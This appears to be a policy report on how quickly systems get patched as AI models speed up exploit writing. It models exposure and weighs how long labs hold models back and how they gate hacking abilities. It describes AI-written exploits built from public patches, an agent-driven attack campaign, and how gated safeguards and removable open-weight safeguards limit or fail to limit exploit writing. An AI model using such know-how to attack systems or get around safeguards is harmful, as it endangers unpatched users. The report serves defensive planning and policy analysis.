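For a whole population, let S(t) be the share of machines still unpatched t days after capable attackers could first know of the flaw, and let a be the exploit delay. The average exposure per machine is then the area under the curve after day a:

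total exposure = ∫ S(t) dt, from t = a to t = H

H is the end of the period of interest, such as one year or the life of the device. Without an end date, the area would keep growing for as long as some machines stay unpatched. The security expert Bruce Schneier proposed the same measure in a 2001 essay on his site, Schneier on Security. He described a graph of danger against time and said the goal was to make the area under it as small as possible. The exposure window, by contrast, is the time until fewer than 10% of machines are vulnerable.

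The area is more reliable than subtracting one average from another. With a half-life of 100 days, machines take an average of 144 days to get the patch. If an exploit takes 150 days to write, 35% of the machines are still unpatched at that point, and the average exposure across all machines is 51 days. Subtracting the averages would give an exposure of zero.

### The time before users can get a fix

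Until users can get a fix, the share of vulnerable machines stays at 100%. If that takes L days, the curve with a never-patched share p starts on day L instead of day 0:

S(t) = p + (1 − p)e^(−λ(t − L)), for t after day L

When p is below 10%, the exposure window is

L + (1/λ) × ln[(1 − p)/(0.1 − p)]

The right value of L depends on how attackers learn of the flaw. If they learn of it from an advisory that comes with a patch, L is close to zero for anyone who gets software straight from its maker. L can also be short for Linux users. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) found that four large Linux distributors shipped fixes a median of one day after flaws in software from Glasswing's partner companies became public.

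Sometimes a flaw becomes public before there is a patch. Among exploited flaws where this happened, Bonhomme and Dulaunoy found a median wait of 13.3 days for a patch, and the middle half of the waits ran from about 5 to 42 days. *Talos* (Huang, D'Angelo and colleagues, 2017), an older study of five open-source programs, found an average wait of 52 days. Developers fixed 43% of those flaws within a week but took more than a month to fix a third of them. Writing a correct patch was often the slow part. Of 21 flaws with detailed records, nine took two to six attempts to fix.

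L is longest when attackers find the flaw themselves, because it then includes all the time the maintainer spends working in private. Mosk examined reports from the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that buys flaws from researchers and passes them to software makers. Before Glasswing, its partner companies fixed only 28% of these flaws within 90 days, and the geometric mean delay was about 109 days. Adding this delay would lengthen a 332-day exposure window to 441 days, but only for flaws that an attacker had also found.

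### The CSET model

In 2022, Andrew Lohn and Krystal Jackson of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) modelled the race between patching and exploitation in *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields*. They fitted three curves to earlier data:

- Share of flaws with a patch t days after disclosure: 1 − e^(−(t/18.2)^0.57)
- Share of machines with the patch t days after its release: 1 − e^(−t/144)
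- Share of flaws with an exploit t days after disclosure: 0.135 × t^0.349 × e^(−0.00079t)

The patch-writing curve covers only the 22% of flaws that became public before they had a patch. Half of these flaws have a patch by day 10. The exponent of 0.57 means that the longer a flaw goes unpatched, the less likely developers are to patch it on any given day, so the curve flattens. The exploit curve reaches 50% around day 50 and levels off near 80% because some flaws never get an exploit.

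To find the share of machines still unpatched, the model adds the writing delay to the installation delay. If f(s) is the chance per day that the patch appears on day s, then

U(t) = 1 − ∫ f(s) × (1 − e^(−(t − s)/144)) ds, from s = 0 to s = t

Multiplying U(t) by the share of flaws that have an exploit gives the share of machines that attackers can break into. This share peaks at 41% on day 55, when 79% of machines are unpatched and 52% of flaws have an exploit. After a year it is 8.5%. This assumes that flaws which are quick to exploit are no quicker to patch than others, which Lohn and Jackson acknowledge may be false.

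The model is most useful for comparing technologies. Running its equations with different inputs gives these results for day 100:

| What changes | Exploitable machines on day 100 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 37% |
| Developers write patches instantly | 31% |
| Owners install patches five times as fast | 10% |
| Attackers write exploits instantly | 60% |
| Both sides write instantly | 50% |

Lohn and Jackson concluded that installation is the bottleneck, and that AI-written exploits would help attackers more than AI-written patches would help defenders. In their policy brief of the same title, they write that fivefold faster installation would reduce exposure on day 100 "by 400 percent". Exposure can't fall by more than 100%, and the equations give a drop of about three-quarters.

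AI can now produce exploits faster than the 2022 exploit curve shows. Mythos Preview turned 16 of the 39 patches tested by Xiao and colleagues into working exploits before users would normally have had the updates. On the 2022 curve, exploits take 26 days to reach the same share, 41%. Attackers no longer need a restricted model to do this. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports an October 2026 test in which GLM 5.3, a model anyone can download, wrote exploits from Firefox fixes that were public but had not yet reached users. It succeeded for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

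At least one attacker has worked at this speed. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) cites a campaign in which an attacker used hundreds of AI agents against PaperCut, a print-management program. The attacker first ran code on a victim's machine in under four hours and broke into at least 440 systems in 48 countries. The "exploits written instantly" row is therefore closer to current conditions than the original curve, though it still overstates the danger because models fail on many patches.

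The model's other assumptions have weaknesses unrelated to exploit writing. It assumes that every machine is eventually patched, which is wrong for routers and controllers. It also treats each flaw separately, so it assumes that owners install a patch just as quickly when a thousand others are waiting. Lohn and Jackson took the 100-day half-life from *The Attack of the Clones*, although that study's typical figure was 45 days. The conclusion that installation is the bottleneck still holds despite these weaknesses, and faster exploits strengthen it.

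### A worked example

Suppose a maintainer releases a patch on day 0 and attackers have an exploit the same day. The table compares machines patched at the CSET rate, self-updating software with 10% of copies still unpatched after a week, and a group of machines in which 20% never get the patch and the rest get it at the CSET rate.

| Days after release | CSET rate | Self-updating | 20% never patched |
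|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 95% | 10% | 96% |
| 30 | 81% | Under 0.1% | 85% |
| 63 | 65% | 0% | 72% |
| 90 | 54% | 0% | 63% |
| 180 | 29% | 0% | 43% |
| 365 | 8% | 0% | 26% |
| Below 10% after | 332 days | 7 days | Never |

These figures are all calculated from assumed rates. At the CSET rate, the average machine is exposed for 144 days. After 90 days, 54% of the machines are still unpatched and 54% of the total exposure is still to come. The two percentages always match when owners patch a constant fraction of the remaining unpatched machines each day.

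For the self-updating software, average exposure is only three days. But if the fix appears in public source code 19 days before the release, as with the Firefox patches, average exposure rises to 22 days and the exposure window to 26. Even instant installation would remove only three of the 22 days. To reduce the other 19, the maker would have to publish the release sooner or keep the fix out of public source code until the release.

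If 20% of machines are never patched, average exposure in the first year rises modestly, from 133 days to 179. Over five years it rises from 144 days to 480, because the unpatched machines are exposed every day.

### Estimates by type of device

The next table applies the same method to the patching data for real devices, again assuming that attackers have an exploit from the start.

| Devices | Below 10% after | Average exposure in first year | Basis |
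|---|---|---|---|
| Self-updating software | 7 days | 3 days | Assumed rate |
| Same, with the fix public 19 days early | 26 days | 22 days | Measured gap, assumed rate |
| Android phones with monthly updates | 61 days | 40 days | Two measured medians, assumed curve |
| Company machines, exploited flaws | About 9 months | 67 days | Measured curve |
| All Android phones, a third unsupported | Never | 148 days | As above, with a rough unsupported share |
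| Routers updated by hand | Never | 226 days | Curve fitted to two measurements |
| PLCs | Never | 363 days | Assumes 1% a year get a first update |

Only the company row uses a measured survival curve, which comes from Qualys and covers 2024–25. Its exposure figure is calculated as the area under the line joining the measured points, and it excludes any exposure before CISA listed the flaw. The other rows combine measurements with assumptions about the shape of the curve, so a difference of a few days between them means little. The differences between days, months and years are much larger than the likely errors.

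The company row also shows that extrapolating from a half-life can greatly understate exposure. If the open share among Qualys's customers had kept halving every 17 days, it would have fallen below 10% after 56 days, and average exposure would have been 25 days. In the measured data, reaching 10% took about five times as long, and average exposure was nearly three times as long. Half of the total exposure came after day 91, by which time only about one instance in five was still open.

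### What a wave of disclosures adds

Each estimate so far is for a single patch. When AI finds thousands of flaws, maintainers release the fixes over months, and system owners have more of them to install.

Suppose attackers can find all the flaws in a batch on day 0, and maintainers release the fixes evenly over the next 90 days. For t after day 90, the share of flaws still open, averaged across machines, is

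S(t) = (144/90) × (e^(90/144) − 1) × e^(−t/144)

or about 1.39 times the share for a single patch released on day 0. Now suppose also that the number of fixes doubles while owners can install only as many as before. If they divide their effort equally, each fix spreads at half the speed, so the half-life becomes 200 days.

| Situation | CSET rate, below 10% after | Self-updating, below 10% after |
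|---|---|---|
| One fix on day 0 | 332 days | 7 days |
| Fixes spread over 90 days | 379 days | 84 days |
| Twice as many fixes, same capacity | 663 days | 7 days |
| Both | 709 days | 84 days |

Spreading out the fixes adds only 47 days to the exposure window for slow patchers but makes the window for self-updating software 12 times as long. How long users of self-updating software stay exposed depends almost entirely on how fast the maintainer works. Having more fixes hardly affects them, because one automatic update can carry many fixes. For slow patchers, total exposure quadruples when the number of flaws doubles, because each flaw also stays open twice as long.

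If attackers learn of each flaw only from its patch, the 90-day spread is harmless in itself, because each flaw has its own 332-day window. The last window closes on day 422.

Fixed capacity could be even worse than this. If a patching team's whole delay at the CSET rate came from queueing, then by the queueing formula used earlier, it would have spare capacity for only one more fix every 144 days, and a few extra patches a year would make its backlog grow without limit.

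Company data show a milder effect. Between 2023–24 and 2024–25, the number of instances of exploited flaws in Qualys's records rose by 78%, and the half-life, estimated by interpolation, rose from about 12 days to 17. If patching capacity had stayed fixed, the half-life would have risen to 21 days, so the actual increase was slightly more than half of the expected one.

If half-lives rose with volume as they did in the latest year, a doubling in volume would lengthen a 100-day half-life to about 152 days and the exposure window to about 505 days. This extrapolates from a single pair of years, and earlier listing by CISA may explain some of the slowdown. But it is a more plausible central estimate than either no slowdown or the full 663 days.

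Software makers have so far coped better than their customers. Mosk compared 13 large American organisations that had Mythos Preview with 267 Chinese firms that could not use it. The firms with access more than doubled their disclosures relative to the others. Compared with other makers outside China, they took no longer to fix flaws reported by the Zero Day Initiative, and the estimates rule out a slowdown of more than about 13%. The data on fix times cover only flaws that already had a fix. Most of the serious flaws that Glasswing's partners found in the first weeks were not yet public, so the makers may still have a large backlog. Mosk also could not observe when users installed the patches.

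How long such a wave would last is uncertain. In the LessWrong post *Vulnerabilities and exploits where are we headed*, one expert guesses that Mythos Preview and earlier methods had probably found 70% to 80% of the severe flaws in the code they covered, so no later model would find as many old flaws there.

The answer depends on how quickly new discoveries slow down. In Lohn and Jackson's model, the number of flaws found per week falls as t^(−α). For simple automated testing tools, α is between 2 and 4, and new discoveries practically stop within months. For groups of human researchers, α is about 0.4, so after a year they still find flaws at about a fifth of their initial rate. If AI discoveries slow down as gradually as those of human researchers, fixes will keep arriving long after 90 days, and system owners will have to permanently increase their capacity to install them.

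### Which inputs matter most

How much each input matters depends on the period considered. The table starts from a case where 5% of machines are never patched, the rest are patched with a half-life of 100 days, and there is no exploit delay. It then changes one input at a time.

| Change | Exposure window | Exposure in first 90 days | Exposure over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 424 days | 68 days | 228 days |
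| Half-life of 50 days | 212 days | 53 days | 160 days |
| Half-life of 200 days | 848 days | 78 days | 364 days |
| Nobody left unpatched | 332 days | 67 days | 144 days |
| 20% never patched | Never closes | 72 days | 480 days |
| Exploits take 50 days | 424 days | 25 days | 185 days |

In the first 90 days, the exploit delay matters most. If AI cuts the delay from 50 days to zero, exposure in that period rises from 25 to 68 days per machine. The never-patched share makes almost no difference in that time. Over five years, the never-patched share matters more. Raising it from zero to 20% more than triples exposure, while removing the exploit delay increases exposure by less than a quarter.

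The 10% threshold also exaggerates small differences in the never-patched share. At the CSET rate, the exposure window lasts about 650 days if 9% of systems are never patched but never closes if 10% are, although the two populations are almost equally safe. The area under the curve doesn't jump this way, so it is the better measure for populations near the threshold.

Faster exploits increase exposure proportionally more for fast patchers than for slow ones. If the delay before an exploit appears falls from seven days to zero, the average exposure of the self-updating software rises tenfold, from 0.3 days to 3. At the CSET rate, it rises by only 5%, from 137 days to 144. Users who were safe because they patched within a week are now exposed, but for far less time than slower patchers.

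Further progress in exploit writing will matter less than the progress so far. If AI makes attackers ten times as fast, a 50-day delay becomes five days, and average exposure at the CSET rate rises from 102 days to 139. Cutting the delay to zero would add only five more days of exposure.

Historical data do not establish how long the exploit delay used to be. *Certifying Ghosts* (2026) reproduces figures from the Zero Day Clock project, in which the median time from disclosure to the first trusted exploit fell from 771 days for flaws disclosed in 2018 to zero for those disclosed in 2025 and 2026. Like Mandiant's averages, these figures exaggerate the change, because the slower attacks on recent flaws have not happened yet. The data also combine sources that date exploits in different ways. It is reasonable to assume a delay of zero for planning, but the 771-day figure is not a reliable basis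 for estimating how much time defenders have lost.

### When a few devices carry most of the risk

Counting devices treats a laptop and a water pump's controller as equally important. Faghani instead weights each system's exposure by how much damage a break-in would cause, which can produce a very different estimate.

A hypothetical company has 980 laptops and 20 industrial controllers, all with the same flaw. A break-in at a controller would do 100 times as much damage as one at a laptop. Once staff have patched 90% of the laptops and none of the controllers, 118 of the 1,000 devices are still vulnerable. That is about 12%, close to the 10% threshold, but those devices account for 70% of the damage that was possible before patching.

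Connections between systems also matter because an intruder can move from an unimportant machine to a critical one. Faghani simulated 260 connected systems in which AI found flaws at eight times the normal rate. In a network that relied on a few central hubs, doubling patching capacity left a risk score of 0.66 (lower is better), weakening the links between systems by 60% left 0.83, and doing both left 0.62. Faster patching reduced risk more than separating the systems in this test, although the paper's abstract suggests that separation can work better in such networks. The inputs are illustrative values rather than measurements from a real company.

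Exposure also causes harm only if someone attacks. Mosk found that the share of flaws exploited within a month of disclosure fell from 1.4% by 0.9 percentage points at the firms with Mythos Preview, relative to the Chinese firms. In a separate comparison with large firms outside China, the number of exploited flaws did not change. The extra disclosures therefore added to exposure without a visible rise in attacks. But attackers had no access to Mythos Preview in those months, and a flaw that nobody exploited in its first month may still be unpatched on many machines when they get a comparable model.

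The last unpatched machines are in more danger if the number of attackers grows over time. In one version of Cosandal and colleagues' model, each attacker draws in others, and the expected number of attacks per flaw becomes infinite once attackers multiply faster than defenders remove the flaw. At the CSET rate, that would happen if the number of attackers doubled every 100 days or faster. Real attackers cannot multiply forever, and in another version of the model their interest fades. PHP2Shell fits that version better, but attacks on React2Shell multiplied, so owners cannot know in advance whether a flaw they leave open will attract more attackers or fewer.

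## How long to hold a model back before general release

An AI company that restricts access to a new model at first, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, gives defenders time to repair their systems before attackers have an equally capable model. The AI policy researcher Helen Toner calls this period an adaptation buffer. *Beyond Glasswing* (Ee and Kraprayoon, 2026) describes it as the time between the first demonstration of a dangerous ability and its wide availability, when society can prepare. A company can extend the buffer by holding its model back, but only until someone else releases an equally capable one.

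### What a delay can achieve

The table estimates the share of flaws still open when a delay ends, averaged across machines. It assumes that defenders get the model on day 0 and that maintainers release the fixes evenly over the next 90 days. Owners then install them at the rates used earlier: 90% within a week for self-updating software, a half-life of 100 days for other computers, and the MikroTik curve for routers.

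| Delay | Self-updating software | Other computers | Routers updated by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 88% | 99% | 99% |
| 30 days | 70% | 97% | 98% |
| 63 days | 33% | 87% | 91% |
| 90 days | 3% | 74% | 83% |
| 168 days | 0% | 43% | 64% |
| 198 days | 0% | 35% | 60% |

A three-month delay is nearly long enough for software that updates itself, but other computers need much longer. A delay still helps them, because each day of it leaves attackers one less day to use the new model against unpatched machines. By that measure, a 63-day delay would remove about a third of their total exposure, and a 168-day delay about two-thirds.

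The 90-day schedule for writing fixes is optimistic. About seven weeks after Anthropic's partners got Mythos Preview, maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 serious open-source flaws that the company had reported. On this schedule, roughly half the fixes would have been out by then.

### Using the time

Ee and Kraprayoon compare delaying a model's release to a pandemic lockdown, which helps most if a country uses the time to produce and distribute vaccines. China kept Covid-19 out for about two years, but its vaccines were less effective than Western ones and many vulnerable elderly people did not take them. A wave of deaths followed the end of restrictions. Defenders could likewise reach the end of a delay with most of their systems unpatched.

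Ee and Kraprayoon worry most about hospitals, water utilities and ports, which often have old systems and few security staff. Access to a model does little for these organisations unless someone turns it into a tool that their staff can use safely. Ee and Kraprayoon want governments to decide which of these organisations need help first, pay for tools built for them, and send engineers to install the tools. A programme run by the American health research agency ARPA-H is already spending more than $40 million on software that finds and patches flaws in hospitals' computer systems.

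Even a large technology company needs time to learn to use a new model well. *Post-Mythos, defenders have months, not years, to prepare for AI-powered hacking* (Buntz, 2026) describes how Cloudflare, which protects and speeds up websites, tested Mythos Preview on more than 50 of its code repositories. A single agent told to look for flaws in 100,000 lines of code covered less than 1% of the lines. Cloudflare got useful results after building an eight-stage system in which about 50 agents each looked for one kind of flaw and another agent tried to disprove what they found. A hospital could not build such a system in a few weeks.

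Cloudflare's security chief, Grant Bourzikas, also warned that companies that rush out untested patches will create worse bugs than the ones they fix. He recommends dividing up networks. Most industrial controllers will never get a patch, so their owners could use a delay in the model's release to divide up their networks or replace the devices.

Ee and Kraprayoon acknowledge that delays also have drawbacks. Organisations with early access gain an advantage, everyone else waits longer for a useful product, and outsiders find it harder to check the company's claims.

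### A game between a lab, defenders and attackers

*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) tries to calculate the best delay. It models a release as a game in which the lab moves first, choosing how many weeks defenders have the model before attackers get it. If the delay is zero, everyone gets the model at once. The lab can also withhold it from both sides.

The defender and the attacker then work on the same few flaws for 48 weekly rounds, and each side attempts one step on one flaw per round. The defender has to find a flaw, then write, test and release a patch. Owners install the patch at a steady rate, and every machine has it nine weeks after release. The attacker has to find a flaw and write an exploit, or wait for the patch and work backwards from it. Each week that the attacker uses an exploit, the damage equals the share of machines still unpatched.

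The model that each side has determines its chance of completing a step in a given week:

| Step | Claude Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Find a flaw | 22% | 31% |
| Write an exploit | 14% | 26% |
| Work backwards from a patch | 17% | 29% |
| Write a patch | 24% | 31% |
| Test a patch | 29% | 37% |

The lab chooses W to maximise

defenders' welfare − c × W

where welfare is the expected damage counted as a negative number, less a small cost for each step the defender takes, and c is what a week of delay costs the lab.

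A step with a chance q of success each week takes 1/q weeks on average. If both sides have Opus 4.6, an attacker who finds a flaw independently needs about 11.7 weeks to exploit it, and the defender needs 13.2 weeks to release a patch, including one week for the release itself. If both have Mythos Preview, these times fall to 7.1 and 10.2 weeks, and the attacker's lead grows from about 1.5 weeks to 3. If only the defender has Mythos Preview, the patch comes out about 1.5 weeks before the exploit.

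The full game gives a similar result. One unit of welfare equals the damage from a week of attacks when nobody has the patch. When both sides move from GPT-4o, a 2024 model, to Mythos Preview, the defender's welfare rises only from −13.8 to −13.2, and attacks become more frequent. Keeping the attacker one generation behind raises welfare to −9.5. Landolt and colleagues conclude that defenders benefit from having better models than attackers, and gain little when both sides improve equally.

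They calculate that the best delay for Mythos Preview is 24 weeks. They also recalculated the game 150 times with different values for the models' abilities, and in 95% of cases the best choice was to give defenders a period of early access rather than release the model with no delay.

The figure of 168 days is much less certain. It applies to a game with two flaws, and with one flaw the best delay is 84 days. Landolt and colleagues tried no more than three flaws because the calculation quickly becomes too large, but Mythos Preview found thousands. They also had no data on what a delay costs a lab, so they picked a value from the range in which the best delay is neither zero nor the maximum. A higher cost would shorten the best delay.

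The weekly chances are estimates too. Landolt and colleagues had another model, GPT-5.1, play five security experts and judge each model's abilities from published tests. These estimates probably understate how fast attackers can work. The panel gave Mythos Preview a 29% chance per week of working backwards from a patch, but in Anthropic's experiment it exploited the flaws fixed by eight of 18 Firefox patches in roughly 12 hours.

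The nine-week installation period comes from an industry average that leaves out devices that never get patched, so the game overstates how much of the damage a delay can prevent. The game also assumes that every defender gets early access, whereas Anthropic began by giving access to about 50 organisations.

The result depends most on the assumption that attackers stay one generation behind until the lab releases its new model. The game does not include rival labs, open-weight models or model theft. Landolt and colleagues leave competition between labs for future work.

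### The delays so far

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, and released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public 63 days later, on June 9. By the estimates above, that delay was too short even for self-updating software. However, Fable 5 came with safeguards against hacking, so the public did not get everything that Anthropic's partners had.

The R Street Institute, an American think tank that favours free markets, reports that a federal decision soon barred foreign nationals from using the Fable and Mythos models. Anthropic paused access to both for everyone, including the defenders it had chosen, by then about 200 organisations. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reports that the Trump administration was still debating in late June how to release them. Anthropic has since released newer Fable models to the public.

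In August the Chinese company Z.ai held back an open-weight model, GLM-5.3, for two weeks because of its hacking ability. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that selected security partners could use the model while Z.ai tested and strengthened its safeguards. Two weeks is enough to fix a few urgent flaws, but the table suggests that nearly all the others would still be unfixed. Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control how people modified the model after downloading it.

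### Executive Order 14409

*Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026), which President Trump signed on June 2, set up a voluntary system for sharing advanced models with the US government before release. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models have enough hacking ability to be "covered frontier models". A company can then give the government up to 30 days of access before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", whom the company and the government choose together. The order rules out any mandatory licence.

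A draft had allowed up to 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR. Trump was due to sign the draft on May 21 but rejected it a few hours beforehand.

The 30 days cannot be compared directly with Anthropic's 63, because the government gets the model before the partners do. The makers of browsers and operating systems may therefore start work a month later. If the company has already fixed its public release date, each day of government-only access leaves those makers one less day to write fixes. Cutting the government's period from 90 days to 30 may well have helped them. The order also sets no minimum time between giving partners the model and releasing it to the public, and that period matters more for patching.

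Government access could still speed up repairs if officials pass on the flaws they find. The order told the Treasury to set up an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse within 30 days, working with the NSA, CISA and companies that choose to take part. The clearinghouse is meant to keep different groups from scanning the same software, check that reported flaws are real, help decide which to fix first, and coordinate the distribution of patches. Checking reported flaws is one of the slowest steps in Anthropic's own process, so shared reviewers could save maintainers and AI companies a lot of time.

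Whether the clearinghouse can do this depends on its funding and on whether developers take part. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the Treasury did not specifically request clearinghouse funding for fiscal year 2027, and that the voluntary system will have gaps if major developers stay out. It also warns that hackers may target the sensitive information that federal agencies collect. A government list of unpatched flaws would be especially valuable to them.

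The order also asks CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate, but it provides no new money for this. Ee and Kraprayoon want help for the same sort of organisation.

### Rival labs

A lab's delay protects defenders only until attackers can get an equally capable model elsewhere. Competitors were close behind Mythos Preview from the start. In the UK AI Security Institute's simulated attack on a company network, Mythos Preview succeeded in three of ten attempts in April, and a newer version succeeded in six. Buntz reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded in two of ten.

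A joint assessment by the British institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found that four publicly released closed models had completed the same attack by August (UK AISI / CAISI). The two best succeeded in six and seven of ten attempts. Rivals had therefore released models with this particular ability within about four months of April. The testers switched off the models' safeguards, so ordinary users would have had more trouble. A company that runs a closed model can also watch for misuse and ban customers, which makes a rival's closed release less damaging than an open-weight one.

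In May, Lee Klarich of the security company Palo Alto Networks estimated that defenders had three to five months before attacks with AI-written exploits became normal. That period ended between mid-August and mid-October. VulnCheck's attack figures stop in June and Google's in August, so they cannot show whether he was right.

### How far behind open-weight models are

Nobody can withdraw an open-weight model, and users can remove its safeguards. Once attackers can download a model as good as the one a lab is holding back, the lab's delay no longer gives defenders any advantage.

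| Who measured it | Open-weight model | How far behind in hacking ability |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Models from January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| UK AI Security Institute | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 (August 2026) | 6 to 7 months |

The British figures come from AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. On 70 short tasks, such as analysing a program or attacking a website, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. On the simulated company network, it got as far as a model almost seven months older. The institute trusts the second comparison less because it is based on few networks. It also made no special effort to improve the open-weight models' performance, so the true gap may be slightly smaller.

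CAISI separately found that GLM-5.2 was about as good at hacking as Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February. Epoch AI measured GLM-5.3 in October with its own index and found a longer lag. This does not necessarily mean that open-weight developers have slowed down, because the methods differ and closed models improved unusually fast in April.

These lags roughly limit how long a delay is useful. Landolt and colleagues recommend 168 days, or five and a half months, which falls within the range. If an equally capable open-weight model appeared after only four months, the last six weeks of that delay would protect nobody.

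A lab cannot know in advance when someone else will release an equally capable model. Suppose there is a 15% chance of this happening at the end of each month. A six-month delay then gives defenders an average head start of 4.2 months. Doubling the delay to 12 months raises the average to only 5.7 months.

### Whether an open-weight model now matches Mythos Preview

| Test | Closed models | Open-weight models |
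|---|---|---|
| Reproducing known flaws (CyberGym) | Mythos Preview: 83.1% | GLM-5.3: 84.5% |
| Writing exploits that take full control, for flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine (ExploitBench) | Best models: 20 of 41 on average | Kimi K3: 0 of 41 |
| Completing the attack on a simulated company network | Mythos Preview: 3 of 10, later 6 of 10 | Kimi K3: 1 of 10 |

GLM-5.3 matches Mythos Preview on CyberGym, where a model gets a description of a known flaw and has to trigger it. That is easier than finding a new flaw or writing a full exploit. Z.ai ran the test itself, and small differences between two companies' results mean little.

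The other two rows show a much larger gap, but Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, is a month older than GLM-5.3. Z.ai reports that GLM-5.3 more than doubled GLM-5.2's scores on exploit-writing tests. In the American and British tests, GLM-5.2 scored 24% on ExploitBench and Kimi K3 scored 32%, so GLM-5.3 is probably stronger than Kimi K3. Axios reports that GLM-5.3 came behind only Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol among the models Z.ai tested on ExploitBench.

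GLM-5.3 probably falls short of Mythos Preview overall. It was the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's index in October, and a lag of six to seven months from August puts it at the level closed models reached in January or February. An open-weight model released since then may have come closer.

Mythos Preview's lead makes it hard to predict when an open-weight model will catch up. With the usual lag of four to seven months, one would have matched it between early August and early November. But Epoch AI estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend. If open-weight models stay six to seven months behind that trend, they will not reach its level until about May or June 2027. The British institute cautions that the lag it measured does not show whether open-weight models can repeat April's jump.

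Defenders may not have until the later date. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 only about two months after GLM-5.2, using the same base model and making all the gains through further training. Z.ai says hacking ability grew "faster than we expected".

Attackers also don't need a model that matches Mythos Preview at every task. GLM-5.3 can already turn some unreleased Firefox fixes into working exploits for about $1,000 each. For that kind of attack, the head start that began in April lasted about five months.

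In an August post, *The Defender's Window*, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open-weight models were only a few months behind in hacking ability. He mentioned a new one due at the end of the month. He was describing other companies' models, not an OpenAI release, and the date fits GLM-5.3. An article on that model's launch, *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, also treats his post as a response to Z.ai.

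### The case for a short delay

The R Street Institute argues that holding models back leaves most defenders worse off. Attackers keep working whatever American companies do, and a bank or hospital without early access has to face them without the best tools. Large companies tend to get access first, which may also help them against smaller competitors.

R Street argues that if a bank and an attacker have the same model, for example, the bank has the advantage because it can scan its own source code, which the attacker cannot see, and fix flaws permanently. This is a good argument for code the bank wrote itself. But banks also run a great deal of software from other companies, and they have to wait for those companies to write the patches. Much of that software is open source, so attackers can scan it just as easily. In the game by Landolt and colleagues, giving both sides the same model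 increases the attacker's lead because a defender has more steps to complete.

Organisations without early access still gain from the work of those that have it. When Mozilla uses a restricted model to fix Firefox, every Firefox user gets the update. A delay helps most if the first partners write widely used software, but it does nothing for a hospital's own custom programs. Giving verified access to many more defenders would help protect such programs without releasing the model to everyone.

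R Street also claims that a delay achieves little because cheap open-weight models can already find the same flaws. It cites a test by Aisle, a company that sells help with fixing vulnerabilities. Aisle gave eight open-weight models the code containing a well-known flaw that Mythos Preview had found in the FreeBSD operating system, and all eight spotted it. But spotting a flaw in the relevant code is far easier than searching a whole operating system for it, and also easier than exploiting it.

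The argument for release becomes much stronger once attackers can download an equally capable model, because defenders would then be waiting for a tool that attackers already have. A lab could announce a maximum delay, say six months, and promise to release the model sooner if independent tests show that an open-weight model has caught up. It would need to specify the tests in advance, because GLM-5.3's result on CyberGym would have triggered an early release, but its result on a test of exploit writing probably would not have.

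## Restricting who may use a model's hacking abilities

An AI company can release a model to the public but keep some of its hacking abilities from most users, a practice called capability gating. Ordinary customers can use the model to write and fix code, but only approved security staff can get a working exploit from it. A company can keep this restriction in place much longer than it could delay releasing the whole model, because customers can use the rest of the model in the meantime.

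### How a gate works

Companies train a model to refuse certain requests, and many also run separate filters on what users ask and what the model produces. They relax some of these safeguards for customers who prove their identity and explain their work.

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its safeguards passed some requests to a weaker model instead of refusing them, according to the company's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). A programmer whose harmless question looks suspicious still gets an answer, and an attacker gets less capable help, though how much less depends on the task. In the experiment by Xiao and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.8 could trigger nearly as many flaws as Mythos Preview but exploited far fewer. Sending requests to a model of that level would therefore limit exploit writing much more than the search for flaws.

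*Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (OpenAI, 2026) compares how OpenAI's access levels handle a request to build an exploit for React2Shell, the web flaw published in December 2025. A defender might need such an exploit to check a fix. GPT-5.5 with its normal safeguards refused and offered alternatives such as a version scanner. For a verified defender, the same model built a vulnerable test server and an exploit that worked on it, but declined to run the exploit against a live address. GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version trained to refuse less, also wrote the live attack and tested it on a local copy.

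OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) later showed how much the middle level of access restricts. On a set of advanced hacking requests, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% with normal safeguards and 2.0% at the middle level, which is for verified defenders. GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%. OpenAI wrote the test and chose difficult requests, so the middle level may still be useful for everyday defence. The two models differ more in how often they refuse than in skill, and the ordinary model did better on one of OpenAI's harder tests of exploit writing.

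### Anthropic's and OpenAI's programmes

Customers apply to Anthropic through its Cyber Verification Program and to OpenAI through Trusted Access for Cyber, now also called Daybreak. The table summarises the current terms from Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* and OpenAI's overview of Daybreak.

| Tier | Who can apply | Typical work |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Analysing malicious software, responding to attacks, checking whether reported flaws are real |
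| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations, for up to 25 users | Break-in tests of critical systems such as power grids |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Organisations and individuals | Much the same as Defense Access |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | Break-in tests and exploit writing, with models made for this work |

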